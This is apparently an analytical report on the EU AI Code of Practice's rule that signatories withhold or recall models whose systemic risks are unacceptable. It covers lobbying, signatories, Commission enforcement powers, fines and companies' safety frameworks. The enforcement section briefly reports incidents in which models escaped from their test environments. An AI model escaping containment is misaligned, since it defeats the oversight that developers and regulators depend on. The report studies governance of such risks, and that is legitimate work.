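In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025), Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open models, welcomed the provision's effort to make release decisions more transparent through risk acceptance criteria. But it objected strongly to three of the four compulsory risks. It argued that cyber offence could be measured, but that there was no scientific consensus on how to test for loss of control, harmful manipulation or biological and similar risks. It said large companies could produce results that looked relevant, while small and open developers would face "an impossible challenge".

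This objection matters more for the final text than for the draft Hugging Face discussed, because under the July wording a company that cannot determine whether a risk is acceptable must wait. If Hugging Face is right about the science, a careful developer could be unable to release a harmless model, while a less careful one releases its model after a weak test. Hugging Face proposed moving the three risks to the optional list until the Code's next review. The drafters could reply that poor measurement is a reason for caution, at least where the possible harm is very large.

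### What civil-society groups and legislators wanted

Civil-society groups focused on which risks companies had to assess. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute, The Future Society, Pour Demain and Article 19 protested that the third draft had made several risks optional: child sexual abuse material, intimate images made or shared without consent, and risks to fundamental rights. They argued that companies would no longer have to investigate these risks and could choose which ones to consider.

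The list of risks also determines when the withholding provision applies, because a company compares a model with acceptance criteria only for the risks it has identified. If it never identifies large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, it will have no criterion for discrimination and no reason under the provision to withhold the model on that ground. The signatories noted that outside assessment would likewise cover only the risks that companies had identified themselves.

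The signatories also answered the drafters' reasons for the change. The drafters had argued that such risks arise mainly in finished systems, so the companies building those systems should deal with them. The signatories replied that the way a developer trains and fine-tunes a model also affects these risks, and that the Act requires the developer to act even where others have duties too. The drafters had also argued that systemic risks must come from a model's high-impact capabilities. In reply, the signatories relied on a March 2025 letter from the Act's negotiators in the European Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency, who denied that the law required any further narrowing by severity. The Act's definition partly supports each side, since it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities but also covers harm to fundamental rights.

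Neither the joint letter nor the Ada Lovelace Institute's own statement contains a call for fixed risk thresholds, outside approval of releases or a firmer duty to stop. The institute came closest when it said that the third draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted" since the first, though it welcomed changes that would make it harder for companies to exempt themselves from independent assessment. It also welcomed a mechanism for sharing information before deployment, but wanted it to be more robust. The mechanism may have been the early assessment that industry was trying to remove.

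Others criticised the Code's general direction without identifying what was wrong with the rules on stopping. Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the Code might merely legitimise existing practices. CAIDP, a US-based digital policy group, told the AI Office that the draft was moving further from the spirit of the Act, transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's effort to be friendly to business was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

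The co-chairs of a European Parliament working group welcomed the final text. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they urged the Commission and member states to resist efforts to weaken it, and stressed that its effect would depend on whether the AI Office monitored and enforced it.

### Which requests match changes in the text

Several requests preceded a matching change, but the timing alone does not show that the requests caused the changes. Hundreds of people commented on each round, and the drafters may have reached the same conclusions independently. Where the drafters explained a change, their explanation is better evidence of why they made it.

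| Who asked | Request | What happened | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Delete the withholding provision | It stayed in every later text | None, request refused |
| ACT | Stop requiring that the AI Office receive the report used internally | The second draft dropped the rule | The drafters cited respondents' objections |
| ACT | Remove any suggestion that companies need the AI Office's permission | The second draft expressly required no authorisation | Request and change coincide |
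| Authors of an unsigned industry paper | End six-monthly reports on following the Framework and on its adequacy | The third draft dropped the first and made general reviews yearly | The drafters cited companies' objections to paperwork |
| Google | Change KPIs that set perverse incentives | The third draft dropped all KPIs | The drafters gave a similar reason |
| Google and Microsoft | Make discrimination an optional risk | The third draft did so | Request and change coincide |
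| Authors of *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* | Delete the early assessment for each model | The final text has no separate assessment of this kind | Request and change coincide |
| CCIA Europe, eco and others | Make outside assessment voluntary | The final text requires it, with exceptions | None, request largely refused |
| Hugging Face | Make three of the four compulsory risks optional | All four stayed compulsory | None, request refused |
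| Civil-society groups and the Act's negotiators | Make companies assess risks to fundamental rights | The final text requires companies to look for them, but not to set tiers | Request and change partly coincide |

The request about six-monthly reports comes from *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which argued that the reports would divert safety staff into producing redundant documents. The evidence of influence is strongest for this request and the one about the internal report, because the drafters themselves referred to objections of this kind, though they did not attribute either change to a particular company. Both changes left the duty to stop as it was but made it harder for outsiders to find out whether a company had complied with it. The final text brought back a six-monthly update of the Model Report for the most capable models, which partly reversed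 industry's success on the six-monthly reports.

The case of discrimination is more disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for the change in identical words, and took this as proof that they had coordinated, though both may have copied a trade association's draft. The drafters explained the change by saying that other rules dealt better with some of the listed risks. Google had similarly argued that the list should contain only risks that a developer can mitigate in the model itself. The drafters may have accepted that argument because companies pressed it, or because they found it convincing.

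Companies could also influence the text without asking for particular wording, because the Code was voluntary and needed signatures. The civil-society groups that signed the joint letter feared that this put the chairs "under huge pressure to minimise the Code". One civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big companies' signatures, so the drafters would give them just enough to get them to sign. This is plausible, particularly after Meta's threat, but these critics were not present when the chairs made their decisions.

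None of the companies or groups above publicly asked for the two most important changes to the withholding provision after March 2025. One change made the rule on when a company may proceed firmer. The other dropped the requirement that companies define an unacceptable tier, which would fit the general calls for a simpler and less prescriptive Code. Both changes date from the months in which, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, a few US companies had privileged access. Lobbying by those companies might explain the looser rule on tiers, but it does not readily explain why the duty to stop became firmer in the same months.

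## How binding the final commitment is

Measure 4.2 of the final Code allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Signing up to this rule is voluntary, and a signatory that breaks it does not automatically break the law. The Commission can still act against a dangerous model on the EU market, because its powers come from the AI Act and apply to every provider.

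### Signing, and the alternative to signing

Article 53(4) of the Act allows providers to rely on a code for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation and copyright, and Article 55(2) allows the same for the additional duties that apply to models with systemic risk. Measure 4.2 falls under Article 55(2). A provider that does not sign the code still has every duty in Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it complies.

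According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a company that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office knows less about how it complies. The Code therefore matters even to companies that rejected it, since one with no rule for withholding models would have to explain what it does instead.

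Signing the Code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard would. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by activemind.legal, a company that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the Act, while a code only gives it a way to demonstrate compliance. In Zacherl's copy, the Code's objectives include a caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had followed every Measure and still find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

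Companies could rely on the Code only once the authorities had found it adequate. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before the obligations began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission concluded that the Code met the requirements of Article 56 and left a separate assessment to the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board also found the Code adequate. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) reports that, in the same opinion, the Commission noted that the Code lacked formal KPIs and encouraged later versions to explore metrics.

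The adequacy finding concerns the text of the Code, so it does not show that any company's Framework is good enough. It also did not make the Code compulsory.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had the following list in September 2026. The last row is not part of the list.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
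| Signatories, with no chapter specified | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Pleias, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |

The separate entry for xAI suggests that the other 21 signed the whole Code, but the list does not confirm this. Under Article 56, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a provider without a systemic-risk model may limit itself to the duties in Article 53. If it also signs the safety and security chapter, it must specify which of its models the chapter will cover. Measure 4.2 matters for developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it probably has no practical effect yet for most of the smaller companies on the list.

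The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported some 26 first signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are also missing from it, although a company's absence does not show that it considered the Code and refused to sign.

xAI accepted only the chapter that contains the withholding provision. In a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company said that part of the Act and the Code promoted AI safety, but that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions went too far. At least one developer therefore found a promise to hold back dangerous models easier to accept than the rules on copyright. This fits the lobbying before July 2025, which rarely concerned the withholding provision.

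PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* covered Meta's refusal to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He did not single out the rule on withholding. Because Meta did not sign, Measure 4.2 does not bind it, but Article 55 still applies to any Meta model in the systemic-risk class.

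### What follows if a signatory breaks Measure 4.2

If a company's risk analysis shows that a new model gives unacceptable help with biological weapons and the board releases it anyway, the company has clearly broken Measure 4.2. But the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the provision on fines, does not list breaking a code as a ground for a fine. The grounds it lists are infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

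The European Commission likewise writes in its Q&A that the Code "does not impose obligations". To fine the company, the Commission would have to show that the release infringed Article 55, most likely the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That should be fairly easy, because the company's own analysis found that the remaining risk was too high. The company could also hardly use the Code to demonstrate its compliance.

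A breach of procedure would be harder to punish. If a company released a model before finishing its determination, and the model turned out to be harmless, the Commission could not show that the company had failed to mitigate a risk. It would have to argue that the company had breached its duty to assess risks, which Article 55 also imposes.

The Commission intends to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, so breaking Measure 4.2 is likely to attract its attention even though doing so is not an offence in itself. A signatory may withdraw at any time, so it could in theory leave the Code just before a release that would break it. It would gain little, because it would still be bound by Article 55, would have to demonstrate compliance in another way, and could not take back a Framework it had already given to the AI Office.

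The Commission was more lenient in the first year. In its Q&A, it promised that the AI Office would not consider signatories to have broken their commitments if they did not fully implement the Code immediately. The FAQ says only that the Office will not "necessarily" consider them to have done so. Under both documents, the Office will treat such companies as acting in good faith. The FAQ's example is a company that needs time to build cybersecurity measures, which is very different from one that deliberately releases a model it has found too dangerous.

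Law firms describe the grace period in different ways, but the Commission's Q&A gives three dates:

- **2 August 2025:** the obligations began to apply to providers placing models on the market.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission could begin to enforce them with fines.
- **2 August 2027:** models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

The last date applies to the three models that the drafters named in July 2025 as examples of the systemic-risk class, because all three were already on sale.

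### What the Commission can require of any provider

Article 93 gives the Commission a power that does not depend on a company's signature or its acceptance criteria. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as amended in 2026, the Commission may "where necessary and appropriate" request a provider to do any of the following:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
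- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- (c) restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, so the Commission would normally use point (b) or (c) to address a systemic risk. Only point (b) requires it to evaluate the model first. Under a literal reading, the Commission could therefore ask a company to recall a model without the evaluation it would need before asking for a better filter. A court would probably not apply the provision that way. A recall is "necessary and appropriate" only if the risk is serious and a milder step would not be enough, and the Commission would need evidence of both.

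A company that fails to comply with the Commission's request can be fined, so the request is stronger than the word suggests. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that the power could apply to advanced models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But Article 93 does not let the Commission switch off a model itself, so a company willing to pay the fine could keep selling the model for some time.

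The European Commission has a more direct power under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. Article 5(3) allows it to order interim measures by decision before it opens proceedings for a fine, including measures that prevent a model from being made available on the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission must have found an infringement on a first look at the evidence.

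| | Measure 4.2 | Article 93 | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories | All providers | All providers |
| Who judges the risk | The company | The Commission | The Commission |
| When it applies | The company has not found the risks acceptable, or can foresee that it soon will not | A measure is necessary and appropriate | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement |
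| Model not yet released | The company must hold it back | Not expressly covered | The Commission may block its release |
| Model already released | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, as necessary | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, on request | The Commission may order measures, but the text does not name recall |

Measure 4.2 and Article 93 use nearly the same words for released models. They differ most before release, when Measure 4.2 requires a company to keep a model off the market but Article 93 mentions only restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The interim measures fill that gap, but companies may be able to challenge their legal basis. The regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. A company could argue that blocking a release goes well beyond a detailed arrangement. It could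 also point out that Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine.

Article 93 also lets the AI Office start a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding by decision and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding of infringement. A company could, for example, offer to keep a model behind an API until it had passed a certain test. That promise would bind the company more firmly than Measure 4.2 does, and the Commission could negotiate its terms.

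### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The following two examples show how this works:

- A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 0.03 × 20 billion = 600 million euros.
- For a company with a turnover of 200 million euros, 3% is only 6 million, so the maximum is 15 million euros, or 7.5% of its turnover.

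The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. The official text has a single maximum for all four grounds, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that ignore information requests or deny access to a model.

The Commission has to show that the company acted "intentionally or negligently". It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and proportionality. The company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

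When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account commitments made under a code of practice, but Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, describes adherence to the Code as a possible mitigating factor. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face smaller fines. A smaller fine makes sense for a company that followed the Code and still infringed the Act, perhaps because its tests missed a danger.

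It makes much less sense for a company that signed Measure 4.2 and then ignored it. The broken commitment could help the Commission prove intent, since the company would have known that its own procedure required it to wait. It is unclear whether the Commission could also increase the fine because of the broken commitment.

Even the maximum fine might be less than a large developer's revenue from a successful model. But a company that kept selling the model after a request to withdraw it would give the Commission a second ground for a fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which could put continuing pressure on a company, but it does not set a rate for them or explain when they apply.

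### Can a company avoid the duty by writing lenient criteria?

The main objection to Measure 4.2 is that companies write the criteria that decide when it applies. A company could set them so leniently that it never expects to build a model that would fail them, so on this view the Code binds only companies that choose to set strict criteria.

Three requirements limit a company's freedom to choose its criteria, though each has a weakness. The company must justify the criteria, its Framework must be "state-of-the-art", and it must show the Framework to the AI Office.

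The requirement that a Framework be state of the art works best against a company that is clearly more lenient than its competitors. The AI Office receives the signatories' Frameworks and can compare them. If most developers require strong safeguards once a model can help a beginner make a pathogen, a company that waits until the model can do all the work alone will struggle to defend its choice. But the comparison is much less useful if every company is lenient. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a "market-led consensus" on what Frameworks should contain. Companies competing to release models first could easily settle on a consensus that suits them.

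The duty to justify the criteria avoids this problem, because an argument can be bad even if every competitor makes it. But the Code does not define "acceptable", so the AI Office has no fixed standard for judging the argument. The Office can consult the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, but until the Office issues guidance, it and a company could disagree about the right threshold without either being obviously wrong.

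The AI Office has little time to object between receiving a company's Framework and the model's release. If the company uses the full time allowed for approving and sending a new Framework, the Office has about one working week to read it, and the company can release the model while the Office is still asking questions. The Office is in a better position with later models because it will already know the company's criteria.

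Article 55 answers the objection better than any of these requirements. The criteria determine what the company has promised, but they do not bind the Commission. Since adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, the Commission could find that a company followed its criteria exactly and still failed to mitigate a systemic risk. It could also use Article 93 to request that the company withdraw the model.

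This would take more work than proving that a company had broken its own rule. The Commission would probably need to evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The implementing regulation lets it ask for access to the model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

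The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself.

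A company with lenient criteria may never have to stop under Measure 4.2 alone. It is still not free to release anything, because Article 55 also applies. But under Article 55 the Commission has to prove that the risk was too high, and cannot simply hold the company to its own written limit.

### Models that have not reached the market

Measure 4.2 also covers development and a company's own use of a model, where it is less clear that the Act applies. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks that stem from development, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it is placed on the market. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model in training.

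The Commission does not seem to read the Act that narrowly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also said in October 2026 that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the duties apply during development to any model a company intends to sell in the EU, the Commission could examine the training after the release, even if it could not easily intervene beforehand.

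The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier Q&A, explains that under Recital 97 of the Act, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and then supplies that system or puts it into service. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

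The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a provider's own use in the EU. A company that built a powerful unreleased model into a coding assistant for its engineers in Paris would therefore probably have placed the model on the market, even if no customer used it. This argument would fail if only its engineers in California used the assistant, because the company would not have put the system into service in the EU. The rule that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider puts a system containing it into service also comes from a recital, which helps interpret the Act but cannot create a duty by itself.

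Measure 4.2 covers a signatory's own use of a model, and its wording does not distinguish between use inside and outside the EU. But the Commission's Q&A on the Code states that the Code does not extend existing obligations, which a signatory could cite to argue that its commitment goes no further than the AI Act.

Even if the promise goes further, the Commission would struggle to enforce it. It can fine a company only on the grounds in Article 101, and internal use outside the EU may not infringe the Act. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern the market, so they would not stop a company from training a model or using it internally. For models used only internally, a signatory's commitment under Measure 4.2 may be the only European rule that applies, and compliance depends largely on the company's willingness.

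### Enforcement up to December 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Office supervised providers by discussing with them how they assessed and mitigated risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

Those powers took effect on 2 August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced several new ways to report violations, including a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on others' models. The whistleblower tool could be particularly useful for enforcing the withholding provision, because an employee might be the only person willing to tell the AI Office if executives overruled their own safety staff.

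The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests:

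- One concerned the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. It concerned those summaries and compliance with copyright law.

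Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. None of the published descriptions mentions acceptance criteria or decisions to withhold a model. The questions on external evaluations and monitoring are still relevant to Measure 4.2, because a company uses both to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The safety requests followed several incidents in which models escaped from their test environments. According to etailment, the Commission's spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. By October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Arab 48 says the replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq links the same figure to training data and copyright, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer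 questions about safety. Arab 48 also notes that a request for information does not establish that a company has broken the rules.

On 2 December, Mätzler still treated the August requests as the main enforcement step. None of these accounts reports a fine, a binding commitment or a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act within months of the Act applying to the largest online platforms in August 2023, but imposed no fines in those early cases during the first year.

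## How signatories have applied the commitment since August 2025

Signatories apply Measure 4.2 through their own Frameworks, so the wording of those documents largely determines when a company must withhold a model. The best-known public texts are the companies' voluntary safety policies, some of which rule out a dangerous release much more plainly than others. Anthropic's pledge was among the closest to Measure 4.2 until February 2026, when the company dropped it from its policy and left its legal obligations to separate documents.

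A company's public policy may differ from the Framework it gives the AI Office. The Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where necessary, so a gap in a public policy does not prove that the Framework has the same gap.

### A model text for the stopping rule

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, and any company may copy it. It draws mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. In the August 2025 version, the company promises that if it finds that its risks, individually or combined, are unacceptable "or may soon be", it "will not proceed" with developing, supplying or using the model until new mitigations make the risks acceptable and keep them so. If the model is already on sale, the company will "restrict, withdraw, or recall the model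 as necessary". It must then assess the risks again before proceeding.

This wording covers almost everything in Measure 4.2 in a few sentences. The main difference is that Measure 4.2 requires a favourable finding before a company can go ahead, whereas METR's clause applies once the company's process "reveals" an unacceptable risk. Read alone, the clause would let a company proceed after an inconclusive assessment, but the summary at the front of METR's document allows it to proceed "only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable".

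METR also suggests risk tiers. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing the model, the company would also need to check the identities of customers who want the advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for misuse, and make its best efforts at refusal training and filters.

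The tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models that make a non-expert significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR presumes that a model has reached this tier if it performs about as well on the relevant tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. As a precaution, the developers of those three models had treated them as possibly reaching an equivalent threshold and had added safeguards. In METR's example, the company would not openly release such a model's weights. It could still sell access if thousands of hours of adversarial testing had not uncovered a universal jailbreak and its other safeguards were in place.

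None of the tiers METR defines would require the company to refuse every kind of release. The final Code permits this because it dropped the earlier requirement for an unacceptable tier. METR's text still uses the phrase "unacceptable systemic risk tier" in places, probably because METR based an older version on the third draft.

METR's example document is a better guide to the stopping rule than to the thresholds. In its revision of 18 November 2025, METR wrote that it did not believe the example was state of the art or that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A real signatory needs a Framework that meets both standards. METR aimed to meet or exceed the Code's requirements but warned that the text might not fully comply.

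In the revision, METR also interprets the Code in two ways that would make companies' Frameworks easier to challenge. First, it interprets the Code as requiring a Framework to describe how the company will carry out Commitments 2 to 6. These include Commitment 4, so on this reading a Framework without a rule on when to stop is incomplete. Second, METR points to the Code's definition of "state-of-the-art", which "goes beyond best practice", so a company could not defend a lenient threshold merely by showing that its competitors use the same one.

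### The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Companies' own safety policies also commonly include conditions for halting deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies it analyses include those of the signatories Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and xAI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several developers' policies, as they stood in November 2025, with the Code. The comparison is the institute's own, so it does not show that the companies wrote these policies to implement the Code.

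The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, almost three months before the final Code, so OpenAI could not have written it for that purpose. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient for deployment. The leadership can accept or reject this advice, and a committee of the board "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action".

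The arrangement is compatible with Measure 4.2, which does not specify who at the company must find the risks acceptable. If the advisers found the safeguards insufficient but the leadership wanted to release the model anyway, the leadership would have to find the risks acceptable itself, using the company's criteria, and explain in the Model Report why it disagreed with its own experts. The third draft might have allowed it to release the model after simply noting their advice.

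At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" triggers a response plan, which one or more of the company's governance bodies must review and approve. Future of Life Institute takes this description from version 2.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, although version 3.0 had appeared on 22 September 2025. The plan could involve delaying the release, but approving it does not establish that the risk is acceptable. A company that relied on such a procedure under the Code would still need a rule against releasing the model until the plan has worked.

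Google DeepMind also intends to share information with the appropriate government authorities when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had no written requirement to notify an outside body when tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. This difference could matter for a model that a company never releases, because the Code does not require a Model Report for it.

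xAI's risk management policy is the hardest of the three to reconcile with Measure 4.2. The company published it on 20 August 2025, after the Code was final. It limits deployment by means of thresholds linked to benchmarks (standard tests of a model), and xAI can restrict some functions to trusted parties, revoke accounts or temporarily shut systems down. But xAI also argues that the expected benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The Future of Life Institute infers that a bad test result may not automatically lead xAI to pause development or stop deployment.

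xAI's argument recalls the first draft of the Code, which would have let a company continue on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis. The final text has no such exception, but one benchmark result does not settle whether a risk is acceptable. xAI could reasonably decide that a high score on a biology quiz overstated the danger and that other evidence mattered more. What Measure 4.2 does not allow is for xAI to find a risk unacceptable under its criteria and then release the model because it would be useful.

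The policy also named no body responsible for overseeing xAI's risk management and didn't mention internal or external audits, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for both oversight and assurance. Either xAI had another document for the AI Office, or its Framework needed more work. The Commission's lenient approach in the first year would have given xAI time to do that work.

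### Two releases in the Code's first months

Two signatories relied on their own policies when making decisions about releases in August and September 2025. The Future of Life Institute does not report that either company based its decision on the Code.

OpenAI used internal and external assessments to test GPT-5 in the three risk categories it tracks. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that one version, GPT-5-Thinking, had reached the "High" threshold, so OpenAI needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks" before deployment. OpenAI's staff then compiled a report on the safeguards, which outside testers had tried to break. These steps follow nearly the same order as Measure 4.2, in which a signatory assesses the model, holds it until the safeguards are adequate, and assesses the remaining risk. But OpenAI's policy already required these steps, so the release is not evidence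 that the Code changed what the company did.

Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need a comprehensive capability assessment because it was not "notably more capable" than earlier models. The company ran automated tests and compared the model with its predecessors, and on that basis ruled out the capabilities that would have required ASL-4, its next level of safeguards.

The Code also allows lighter checks for some new models, but its test for which models qualify differs from Anthropic's. In METR's paraphrase, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" only if it scores no higher than a reference model on suitable tests, within a negligible margin of error. Any small increase in capability must not materially increase the risk. A model moderately more capable than its predecessor could therefore pass Anthropic's test and fail the Code's. That doesn't mean Anthropic broke the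 Code with Sonnet 4.5, but a company with two sets of rules has to run both checks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why the company dropped it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Anthropic signed the Code, describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment is very close to Measure 4.2, and when Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the Code's Frameworks "build upon" its own policy.

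An exception in a footnote weakened Anthropic's pledge, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. If a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. Measure 4.2 of the Code has no exception for what competitors do, so by signing, Anthropic accepted a rule that was stricter than its own policy, at least on paper.

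Anthropic overhauled its policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under one of the industry recommendations, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard, but it writes of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

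Its main reason is a collective action problem, in which each company would be worse off acting alone even if all would benefit from acting together. If Anthropic paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

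Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- **Tests do not give clear answers.** Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily argue that the risk is low. The same tests do not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
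- **Governments have moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt them to act, but political attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Some safeguards are out of reach for one company.** It cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

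The last reason bears most directly on a rule like Measure 4.2. A company that promises not to proceed without a safeguard nobody can build has promised to stop. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it wrote that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Williams and Freund write that the old rule also gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The same incentive exists under the Code, where a company with a strict threshold can avoid a stop by interpreting an unclear test in its own favour.

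Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals, which are not "hard commitments", for improving the company's safeguards. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it has decided to continue. The company also kept its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and promised to maintain or improve them.

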